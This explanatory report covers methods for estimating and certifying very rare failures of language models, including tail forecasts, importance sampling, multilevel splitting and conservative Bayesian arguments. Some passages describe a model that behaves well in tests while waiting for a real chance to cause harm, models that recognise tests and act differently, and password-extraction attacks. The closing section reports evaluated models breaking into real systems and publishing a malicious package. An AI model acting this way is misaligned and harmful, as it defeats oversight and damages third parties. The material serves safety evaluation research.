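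The curvature term depends on the model. If the scores rise faster than a straight line beyond the test, the forecast is too low, and if they level off, it is too high. A developer can't tell from the test with much confidence which will happen, because ten noisy points can look straight even when the tail is curved.

The hidden-failure term appears when deployment includes a rare and dangerous kind of prompt that the test missed, as with the administrator-password fault in the earlier example. It is the most worrying of the three terms because it always lowers the forecast.

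### Failures too rare for the test

A hidden failure mode is a kind of failure too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear in use. If a fraction ε of prompts belong to the dangerous kind, the chance that a test of m prompts misses it and a deployment of N prompts contains it is

(1 − ε)ᵐ · [1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ]

Suppose that ε is one in 100 million, the test has a million prompts and the deployment has ten billion. The test has a 99% chance of containing no prompts of the dangerous kind, while the deployment would almost certainly contain some, about 100 on average. So the developer would have a 99% chance of basing the forecast on ordinary prompts alone.

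Making the test somewhat larger doesn't solve the problem, because it would need about 300 million prompts to have a 95% chance of including even one dangerous prompt. Including only one or two would also make the line unstable, because the ten highest scores would come from both dangerous prompts and other prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum note that the line describes dangerous prompts properly only when the test contains many more of them than the number of scores used to fit the line. With ten scores, that would mean a test of well over a billion prompts.

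A better forecasting method wouldn't help if the scores of ordinary prompts contain no information about the dangerous ones. Recalibrating the forecast on past cases wouldn't solve this, because two tests can give the same forecast even if only one of the deployments will contain a dangerous kind of prompt, and a correction based only on the forecast would change both in the same way.

### Similar on average, different at the extremes

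Showing that test prompts closely resemble real ones on average isn't enough to rule out hidden failures. Schwarzer and Niekum prove this for two standard measures of the difference between distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the Wasserstein distance. However small both are, the distributions can have very different extremes if the deployment is large enough.

Their proof uses risk scores that follow an exponential distribution in the test. In deployment, nearly all scores follow the same distribution, but a tiny fraction have a large constant added. Suppose deployment has a billion prompts, two in a billion have the raised scores, and the score exceeded once in a billion prompts is at least 10 higher in deployment than in the test. By the proof's formulas, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions is then at most about 0.00000003, and the Wasserstein distance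 is at most about 0.00000006. Yet about two of the billion deployment prompts would have scores so high that the test distribution exceeds them only once in 22 trillion prompts.

A sample of a million deployment prompts would have only about a 0.2% chance of including any of the unusual ones, so comparing samples of test and deployment prompts probably wouldn't reveal the difference.

If high scores are at most ten times as common in deployment as in the test, the developer can allow for the difference by forecasting for ten times as many prompts. But to justify the number ten, the developer would need to know how common the extreme prompts are, and the forecast was meant to make measuring that unnecessary.

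### Eleven models on real prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum checked the forecasts on WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. They took 85,601 English prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. They tested six Qwen3 models and five Gemma 3 models, ranging from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, without extra training. Each test used 44 prompts, and they repeated each setting 200 times.

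For all eleven models, the median forecast was too low for at least some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the true highest probability was between 5 and 246 times the median forecast. The smallest and largest ratios both came from Gemma 3 models, with one billion and 27 billion parameters. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

This is the best evidence that the problem occurs outside constructed examples, but 44 prompts is a small test. On a similar score for the smallest Qwen3 model, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. Schwarzer and Niekum suspect that the line overshoots because some scores level off beyond the range the test covers. An offensive first word is also a much simpler failure than a harmful action by an agent.

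### Training a model to fail predictably

If a model's tail is hard to forecast, a developer can change the model instead of the forecasting method. Schwarzer and Niekum randomly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large one that stands in for deployment. They fit the line to the test set, measure how far its forecasts are from the highest scores in the larger set, and adjust the model's weights to reduce that error. They use a new split at every step.

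Without a safeguard, the model could become easier to forecast by becoming more dangerous. In one early version, the forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the probability of the worst failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore blocks any part of an update that would directly raise a prompt's risk score. It also penalises changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

The main language-model experiment was a game in which Qwen3-0.6B had to keep a password secret. Most prompts were moderately hard attempts to extract it, and 0.32% were attacks optimised against the model. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained no optimised attack, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. The training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Forecast probabilities were typically off by a factor of about 57 before the training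 and about 1.8 after it. Recalibrating the forecast, or training the model simply to leak less, reduced the squared error by less than a factor of six.

The advantage was smaller for an agent that had to cross grid maps, a few of which were full of traps. The new training reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, while ordinary training for higher rewards reduced it by a factor of 15. Recalibrating the forecasts afterwards raised these factors to 52 for the new training and 26 for ordinary training.

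The training also lowered the highest password-leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, roughly as much as training the model simply to leak less. A gentler version, meant for developers who want to leave the model almost unchanged, keeps the risk scores closer to their original values. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in a harder password game and 3.2 on the toxic WildChat prompts. The gain on real prompts is modest, because a factor of 3.2 in the squared error is a factor of about 1.8 in the error itself, and the forecast got worse for 7 of the 40 groups of new prompts.

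The method can't remove a failure mode that nobody has found. In both constructed experiments, the training sets contained the same rare kinds of task as the final tests. Schwarzer and Niekum say training needs risk scores from sets as large as the simulated deployment, so they expect the method to be most useful when a developer has to make many forecasts from small tests. To forecast a failure that occurs once in 100 million prompts, the developer would first need a training set large enough to include it.

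### Can training spoil the risk score?

Training a model to score better on a safety measure can make the measure less meaningful. The password score covers only the first token of a reply, so a model could get a low score by revealing the password a few words later. It would then look safer and easier to forecast, even though it leaked the password no less often.

Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from each of three versions of Qwen3-4B. The original model revealed the password in 388 replies, 170 of them only after the first token. Neither the model trained for predictable failures nor the one trained only to leak less ever revealed it. The forecasts also improved under five methods that the training hadn't used, which makes it less likely that the model had merely adapted to one way of fitting the line.

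In Schwarzer and Niekum's first attempt on the toxic WildChat prompts, the measured probability of an offensive first word fell by 47 to 83 orders of magnitude, and the forecasts became far more accurate. But the models had stopped giving usable answers, and most of their replies were strings of asterisks. The penalty meant to preserve ordinary behaviour did not prevent this because it applied to a different token from the risk score. Schwarzer and Niekum don't count these runs as evidence for their method. After they moved the penalty to the right token, the gentler version gave normal answers to 79 of 80 ordinary prompts.

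The password check is itself a small test that found no failures. If the trained model still leaked the password in one reply out of 10,000, a sample of 8,064 replies would have about a 45% chance of containing no leaks.

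## Can rare failures be measured without waiting for them?

A tester can measure a rare failure by making it happen more often and then correcting for the change. Jones and colleagues instead extended a line through the highest scores in a small test to forecast a part of the tail that nobody had sampled. The methods in this section either sample that part deliberately or calculate its probability from the numbers inside the network.

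### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws test cases from a distribution q, called the proposal, in which failures are more common than in real use. Each case then gets a weight that undoes the change. If p(x) is the probability of case x in real use and q(x) is its probability in the test, then

P(failure) = E_q[ (p(x) / q(x)) · 1{x fails} ]

where E_q is the average over cases drawn from q, and 1{x fails} equals 1 if x causes a failure and 0 otherwise.

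Suppose one prompt in 100,000 is a request for an agent to change an administrator password, and 10% of these prompts cause a failure. If no other prompts cause failures, the failure rate is one in a million. A tester runs 1,000 prompts, half of them about passwords and half drawn from ordinary use. Password prompts are 50,000 times as common in the test as in real use, so each failure on one is counted as 1/50,000 of a failure, or 0.00002. About 50 of them fail, and the estimate is 50 × 0.00002 / 1,000, which is one in a million. The standard error is about 14% of the estimate. Sampling only from ordinary use would take about 50 million prompts to be as precise.

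Suppose the tester has overlooked another kind of prompt, which makes up one in 10,000 prompts and also fails 10% of the time. The true failure rate is then 11 in a million. But there is about a 99.5% chance that none of the 500 ordinary prompts in the test produces a failure of this kind, in which case the tester gets the same estimate as before, with the same 14% standard error. That estimate is 11 times too low but looks precise, because the standard error depends only on the failures that the tester observed.

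In the other 0.5% of tests, one of the overlooked failures appears with a weight of about 2, and the estimate jumps to about 2,000 in a million. The estimate is therefore right on average over many tests, though nearly every test gives a figure far too low. If the tester had used no ordinary prompts, even the average would be wrong, because the formula works only if the proposal gives some probability to every case that can cause a failure.

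### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a chain of likelier steps. It needs a severity score s that rises on the way to a failure. The tester sets a series of increasing levels, L₁ to Lₘ, where reaching Lₘ counts as a failure, and multiplies the chances of getting from each level to the next:

P(s ≥ Lₘ) = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ Lₘ | s ≥ Lₘ₋₁)

A one-in-a-million failure can be split into six steps with a 10% chance each. In a typical version, the tester runs 1,000 random inputs and keeps the 100 with the highest scores. The lowest of those 100 scores becomes the first level. The tester then makes small random changes to these 100 inputs, rejecting any change that lowers the score below the level, until there are 1,000 inputs again. The rule for accepting changes also keeps the relative frequencies of inputs the same as in the original distribution.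 Repeating this for all six steps takes about 5,500 runs. Plain random sampling would need a million runs to produce one such failure on average.

Splitting can miss failures too. If the early survivors all lie near one kind of failure, the later steps may never reach another kind. And if a failure has no milder version, the score doesn't rise as inputs get closer to it, so splitting can't select the closer inputs.

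### A benchmark with known answers

An estimate of a rare failure is hard to check because the true rate is usually unknown. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) solved this by using models small enough to run billions of times. The models were transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, with one, two or four layers. The rare event was the model outputting one particular token. The models always output their most likely token, so only the input was random.

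Wu and Hilton used eight kinds of input, such as Python code and Spanish text, and drew every token independently. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind to find the true probabilities. For each model and kind of input, they picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, so plain sampling would almost never produce the target token.

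Two of the methods used importance sampling. One sampled input tokens more often if they tended to raise the target token's score, and treated each position separately. The other took a random walk through whole inputs, so it could find combinations of tokens that raised the score together. The first method did better on the smaller models and the random walk did better on the larger ones, which Wu and Hilton think respond more to combinations.

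The other two methods used activation extrapolation. Activations are the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. The tester runs ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to the activations or to the scores the network computes from them, and estimates the probability of the rare event from the tail of that distribution. This is a learned tail like those in the earlier sections, except that it describes the inside of the network.

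The simplest version fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. A better version, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), splits the activations from each input into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, treating the two parts as independent. This produces about 4.3 billion artificial samples from 65,536 real inputs.

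Both importance sampling methods beat QLD, and QLD beat the normal distribution, which was barely better than giving every token the same estimate. But importance sampling works only if it can find inputs that cause the event. Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Finding an input that produces a particular code is infeasible, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Testers could have similar trouble finding the input that triggers an AI system that misbehaves only when it sees a secret phrase.

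### Heavy tails inside the network

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, examined each method's errors on the same benchmark. Importance sampling often found no triggering input for the rarest tokens and gave an estimate of zero. QLD's estimates tended to be too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

QLD's error comes from treating uncorrelated parts as independent. Suppose an event happens when both parts are very high, and each part is very high on one input in 1,000. If the parts are independent, the event's probability is one in a million. If they are always very high together, it is one in 1,000, and if they never are, it is zero. The overall correlation can be zero in all three cases.

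Parulekar and Liu instead applied multilevel splitting to the activations. Activations can change by tiny amounts, whereas changing a text means replacing at least one whole token. They measured severity as the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token.

Splitting needs a starting distribution, so Parulekar and Liu had to fit one to the activations. In these models, a few dimensions of the activations vary far more than the rest, and extreme values are more common than under a normal distribution. A fitted normal distribution therefore gives too little probability to the region where the rare event happens, so they used the heavier-tailed Student t distribution instead. When they tuned the method, versions with a normal distribution had a median loss 5.12 times that of matching versions with the Student t. Some estimates for strings of hexadecimal characters were still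 far too low, and they traced this to a remaining mismatch in the tail.

They also changed how to score the estimates. Wu and Hilton's measure of error is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, Parulekar and Liu use

loss = ∫ (t − p) · (t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = p̂

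The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets the penalty for underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5, a tenfold underestimate and a tenfold overestimate give about the same loss. With α = 2 and no ε, the formula becomes Wu and Hilton's measure, which gives a loss of 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate and 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate. When averaging over tokens, the researchers also weight the losses so that the same relative error counts about equally at every level of rarity.

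The choice of α changed which method performed best. At α = 1.5, splitting beat every other method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. At α = 2, QLD beat splitting because QLD's estimates were usually too high. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release might reasonably prefer QLD for the same reason.

This kind of scoring can detect errors in the tail that ordinary scores miss, because it compares each estimate with a known probability instead of a single outcome. But it works only where someone has already measured the probability by brute force. Even 4.3 billion inputs contain only about four cases of a one-in-a-billion event, so the measured probability has a relative standard error of about 48%.

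Parulekar and Liu say their method can't certify a model as safe. It gives a probability under the fitted distribution, and splitting may reach activations that no actual text would produce.

### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses importance sampling to estimate a single prompt's chance of producing a harmful response. The researchers create an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its activations, which makes it less likely to refuse. They sample responses from this version, and another model judges which are harmful. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful response, that response counts as a thousandth of a failure.

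A model altered too strongly writes responses that the original would almost never give, and these add very little to the estimate. The researchers therefore blend the two models' word probabilities, or let the original model take over after the first few words. They choose the settings that should make the estimates most precise.

The tests of the method covered 313 harmful requests and five models with safety training. Its estimates from 1,000 samples per request generally agreed with plain-sampling estimates from 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 plain samples would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful response.

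Needing less computation let the researchers measure how much the wording of a request matters. They had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. Rewording often changed the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for Microsoft's Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion, but the most dangerous rewording raised it to 1.5 in 1,000. The lower figure is far too small for a check with 10,000 samples to confirm.

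These estimates could also improve forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues, who mostly used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. They measured the risk of 30% of the reworded requests and predicted the worst-case risk among the other 70% quite accurately. But the split was random, so rewordings of the same request probably appeared in both groups, which makes the task easier than predicting the risk of entirely new requests.

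The method requires access to the model's weights, and any mistakes by the judge carry over into the estimate. The experiments covered only single responses, not agents that take many steps.

The unsafe version may also fail in different ways from the original. Suppose the original model sometimes begins with a refusal and then gives the harmful answer anyway, while the unsafe version always complies at once. Samples from the unsafe version would then contain hardly any failures of the first kind. Blending the two models ensures that any response the original could write has some chance of being sampled, but that chance may still be too small. If the blend averages the two models' probabilities at each word, a 100-word response could still be 2¹⁰⁰ times less likely under the blend than under the original.

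### A method from statistical physics

Physicists have long studied rare events such as sudden changes in the arrangement of molecules. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts their methods to TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories. One aim was to estimate how often the model writes text that is very hard to read.

They gave each completion x a readability score φ(x), which is high for difficult text, and sampled from a "tilted" distribution:

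p_λ(x) ∝ e^(−λφ(x)) · p(x)

A negative λ makes difficult text more common. To sample from the tilted distribution, the program cuts a completion at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that depends on λ. The researchers gradually increased the tilt in each direction, using ten strengths. They then weighted all the samples and combined them into one estimate of the original distribution.

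With about 400 million generated tokens for each approach, tilted sampling measured probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling could. The tails were far from those of a normal distribution. Doubling the run length changed some far-tail estimates by nearly their own size, so these estimates are probably right only to within an order of magnitude.

The hardest text was often repetitive nonsense, such as a name followed by "ru" repeated dozens of times. But the model gave many of these completions a high probability, so a warning based on its uncertainty about its own words would probably have missed them.

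The basic method needs access only to the model's completions, so outside researchers could in principle use it on proprietary models. It also needs a score that changes gradually. Dorman and colleagues point out that if the property of interest is almost always zero, the tester first has to find a smoother measure that rises with it.

### Splitting with access only to prompts and responses

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting to models that the researchers could only send prompts to. Their method, RARETRAP, uses the vocabulary of a freely available model to convert 200 random numbers into a 40-token prompt, and splitting works on those numbers. The study looked at extremely long responses and endless repetition, two failures that waste computing power and are easy to score by severity.

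The table shows the steps for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, where a failure was a response of at least 20,000 tokens.

| Response length in tokens | Share of the previous group that reached it | Share of all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 878 | 10% | 10% |
| 1,719 | 10% | 1% |
| 8,118 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 20,000 | 33.5% | 0.0335% |

The whole estimate took 3,700 prompts. A plain test of that size would produce about one such failure on average, too few for a useful estimate. The estimated rate for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort was 1.3%, from 1,900 prompts.

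Eshra and colleagues also tested ten models with public weights. They compared RARETRAP with plain sampling in four cases, and its average estimate fell within the 95% interval from plain sampling each time. They make no claim about accuracy for much rarer failures, which they could not check this way.

The estimates are also a poor guide to ordinary use, because people don't write prompts by using random numbers to pick tokens. A safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some estimates changed by up to a factor of about 100 when a different model supplied the vocabulary. For one Nvidia model, the estimated rate of very long responses was 54.5% with its own vocabulary and 0.93% with that of a small Qwen model. Eshra and colleagues therefore recommend using the estimates to compare models on the same set of prompts, not to predict how often users will see a failure.

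### Replaying real conversations

By contrast, OpenAI's deployment simulation, which replays past conversations, has realistic prompts but doesn't make rare failures more common. In 60 comparisons across three model releases, Williams and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of the predicted and actual misbehaviour rates.

The simulation also predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. It was right 92% of the time for disallowed-content categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that have caused trouble before. However, its estimates for GPT-5.4 were better than assuming no change in only 11 of 20 categories. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, its estimates were better in 8.

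Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as how tools responded. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Tools are hardest to simulate for agents, whose actions depend on files and services outside the conversation. In an experiment on coding agents, a second model simulated the tools, with access to the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of earlier tool responses. A model asked to tell real runs from simulated ones then did no better than chance.

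Another advantage of realistic conversations is that models are less likely to recognise them as tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the runs from each type of conventional test, but only 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones. Importance sampling over prompts could lose this advantage, since prompts chosen to cause failures may look more like tests.

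Williams and colleagues warn that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. They suggest that future versions of the simulation replay more of the conversations likely to go wrong and then correct for the oversampling, which is a form of importance sampling. Even that would not be enough if a new model has new tools whose risks don't show up when old conversations are replayed.

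### Estimating failure from a network's structure

The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate the probability of catastrophe without finding any input that causes one. It is particularly worried about a model that deliberately behaves well in tests and waits for a real opportunity to cause harm. Such a model would probably mistake a test for a real opportunity occasionally, though perhaps too rarely for testers to see it. Its probability of catastrophe would still be much higher than a harmless model's, because catastrophic actions are too complicated for a model to be likely to take one by accident. Even a rough estimate could therefore distinguish the two.

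The estimate would come from the network's structure. In the Center's example, an action is catastrophic only if 20 measurements of it are all too large. Suppose researchers find 20 features inside the network, each of which makes one measurement too large and is active for one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability of catastrophe is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small for any test to measure.

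However, features in a real network are not independent, and there may be far too many correlations for anyone to understand. If a single cause, such as a sign that nobody is watching, activates all 20 features, the probability could be as high as one in 100. Missing that one correlation would make the estimate wrong by 38 orders of magnitude.

Correlations can also cause errors in the simplest way to automate the calculation, which fits a distribution to one layer's activations and uses it to work out the distribution for the next. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no answer from the input, and the next layer computes the same answer again and checks whether the two match. They always match, but if the fitted distribution captures only that each answer is "yes" half the time, the method gives a 50% chance of a match, as if the answers were independent.

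The Center replies that an estimate doesn't have to capture every correlation. Accurate estimates are probably infeasible in general, even for some simple logical formulas. But if training made a model dangerous, the training process contained the information that explains why. The Center hopes to start with an estimate that treats the network as random and update it alongside training, so that it takes in the same information using a similar amount of compute. This is still a research plan, and when the Center proposed it, the Center's methods had not beaten importance sampling in experiments.

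The Center has since developed a method that estimates the average output of random networks more efficiently than plain sampling. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied simple networks of fully connected layers with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Their method calculates the approximate distribution of the activations at each layer without running the network on any inputs. It tracks means, variances and covariances, as well as higher-order cumulants, which measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one.

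In a test of rare events, the method estimated the probability that an output would exceed a high threshold. It used about as much computation as running 5,695 random inputs, too few for plain sampling to usefully estimate probabilities much below one in 5,695. For probabilities about 100 times smaller, or roughly two in a million, the method's typical error was under 30%. It outperformed every alternative tested until the probabilities were almost 10,000 times smaller.

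Wu and colleagues also proved that their method's advantage over plain sampling grows in proportion to network width, for sufficiently wide networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions. More layers make the problem harder. In networks 256 units wide, their best versions needed about 1,000 times less computation than sampling when the network had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less when it had four. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

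These results only partly answer the objection about correlations. The calculation works partly because correlations between units are small in a wide random network, but training can create strong ones. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network, it learned slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training, perhaps because the method has good guarantees only for random networks.

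One suggestion for trained networks is to separate the weights into a part that training has shaped and a part that is still effectively random, which would probably require a record of the training process. If this worked, a developer could train a model to avoid a dangerous event that had never occurred in any sample. The current method also requires a formula for the distribution of inputs, and nobody has one for the prompts that people will send.

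## What would it take to certify that a catastrophic failure is very unlikely?

The most direct evidence that a system is safe is a long test without failures. If the system fails with probability p on each use, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, any failure rate above 3/n would produce at least one failure in at least 95% of such tests. This gives the "rule of three". After n tests without a failure,

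95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 / n

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 |
| 1.3 million, the size of OpenAI's replay study | 2.3 in a million |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |
| 300 billion | 1 in 100 billion |

For a failure that must never happen, a developer would need something like the last row. If the system will take a billion actions in use, that means 300 tests for every action, or 300 billion tests in total. At one cent each, the tests would cost $3 billion.

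The bound also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the tester notices every failure. If the tester notices only half of them, the bound doubles.

### Lessons from aircraft software

Aviation rules have long required catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, so the requirement isn't excessive (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*).

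In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight (*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*). On average, a single copy would run for about 1.1 million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years to produce one failure. AI developers can run many copies of a model at once, so calendar time is less of an obstacle. But people use language models billions of times a day, so the required failure rate per use is much lower.

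Engineers hoped to save time by finding bugs, fixing them and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the required rate, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years. The bugs that cause failures most often tend to show up first, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it helps less. Littlewood and Strigini add that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that only another long test can rule out such a fault. Retraining a language model raises the same concern, because it can change the model's behaviour in unrelated situations.

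Another idea was to combine several imperfect systems. If an agent takes a dangerous action once in 1,000 tasks and a monitor misses one dangerous action in 1,000, the two would fail together once in a million tasks if their failures were independent. But Littlewood and Strigini explain that even separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Suppose 1% of tasks are difficult, and the agent and the monitor each independently fail on 10% of those and on no others. Each then fails on one task in 1,000, but they fail together on one in 10,000, which is 100 times as often as if their failures were independent across all tasks.

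A good track record doesn't help much either. Someone who starts with no opinion about a development method, and then sees it succeed all n times it is tried, should put the probability that the next attempt succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten AI models without a catastrophe, this gives the eleventh an 11 in 12 chance of being safe. Even that is optimistic if the new model is much more capable than the others.

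### Starting with some confidence

Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what someone with no prior opinion about a system should conclude from a failure-free test. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). The system therefore has only an even chance of surviving another t₀ hours. To support much stronger claims, the assessor needs good reasons for confidence before the test begins.

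Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to use that confidence without overstating it. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, set out an early version. In the version used by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, the assessor gives only the probability P that the system has no dangerous faults. The method then assumes the worst about everything else. Let y be the chance that a faulty system would have passed all n tests. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a failure in the next k · n uses is

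(1 − P) · (y − yᵏ⁺¹) / (P + (1 − P) · y)

and the method picks the value of y that makes this largest. With P = 90% and a million safe uses, the chance of a failure in the next million is at most 2.6%. Over the next five million it is at most 6%, and over the system's whole life it is at most 10%. That last figure is the doubt the assessor started with, so for long periods the test adds almost nothing.

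The method can support predictions of longer failure-free periods when initial confidence is higher. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, give the example of an assessor who is 95% confident that a system has no critical faults. If the system then runs for n hours without a failure, the formula above gives at least a 96% chance that it will run for another 10n hours without one.

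A language model gives some probability to almost any response, so nobody can be confident that its failure rate is exactly zero. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) developed a variant for self-driving cars, which have a similar problem. A car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it causes no more deaths per mile than the average US driver. Bishop and colleagues report that this falls to 69 million miles for someone who is already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than the average driver.

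Justifying the initial confidence is the hard part. For ordinary software, that confidence comes largely from careful design and checking the code against precise requirements, but Bishop and colleagues note that machine learning undermines those checks. A developer could instead use a tail forecast or a learned uncertainty estimate as the initial evidence, but would then need to know how likely it is to be wrong.

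### Doubt about the argument

Suppose a developer presents a careful argument that the probability of catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

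In their example, the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening. The first term is about one in a billion and the second is one in a million, so the total is about one in a million. Lowering the first term to one in a trillion with a better calculation would hardly change the total.

Assuming only a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed is quite generous. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 medical papers if every paper were scrutinised as closely as those in top journals. They also cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11% of statistical results, though most were rounding or copying errors.

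They suggest estimating the chance of a flaw by looking separately at an argument's theory, model and calculations. For a forecast of a language model's failures, the theory might be that the tail has a certain shape, and the model might include the assumption that test prompts resemble real ones. If a reviewer is 99.9% sure of the theory, 95% sure of the model and 99% sure of the calculations, the argument has about a 6% chance of being flawed. If the probability of catastrophe is one in 1,000 when the argument is flawed, the total probability is at least about 60 in a million, however low the forecast.

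Ord and colleagues say that a flawed argument is more likely to have underestimated the risk than overestimated it, because when the stated probability is extremely low, nearly every alternative is higher. They also say that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt, so they reject the objection that no argument could ever be good enough because some doubt always remains. If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, both are flawed only one time in a million, and the second term falls to one in a billion. As with separately written programs, this depends on the two arguments not sharing a mistake.

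The problem is most obvious for the smallest probabilities. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the chance of the Large Hadron Collider creating a disastrous black hole at less than 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of an error in the reasoning is far larger. The same would be true of an estimate of 10⁻⁴⁰ calculated from a neural network's internal features.

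Certified systems sometimes turn out to be unsafe, as the Boeing 737 MAX did. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) applies the same formula to such systems. If assessors are 99% sure that a failure probability is at most one in a billion, and certain that it is no worse than one in 1,000, the probability of failure on the next use is at most about one in 100,000. Safe operation lowers this bound slowly. If assessors are 80% confident that the failure probability is at most one in 100,000, the bound falls to one in 10,000 only after 1,000 uses without an accident.

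A backup argument that limits the risk if the main safety argument is wrong can help much sooner than strengthening the main one. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) imagines that 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability of at most one in 10 million per flight, and the other 10% have a probability of one in 100. A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of up to about one in 1,000. If separate evidence guaranteed that the less safe models had a probability of at most one in 10,000, the passenger's risk would fall to about one in 100,000. A developer of an AI agent might therefore gain more from limiting the damage it can do if it misbehaves than from lowering the main estimate by another factor of ten.

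Ahn and colleagues' warning about 95% confidence levels also applies to the rule of three, since a cautious reader must allow for a 5% chance that the bound is wrong. Lowering that chance to one in a billion changes the 3 in the rule to about 21, so the same bound requires seven times as many tests.

### When a simulation was real

In 2026, Anthropic found that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests of their hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three cases on July 30. One model got into a production database, another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets, according to Alspach's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (2026).

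A fourth case, from January 2026, came to light in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in all four, the testers had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. The same outside partner had built all four tests. As is standard for such tests, the models were running without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic includes in its released models.

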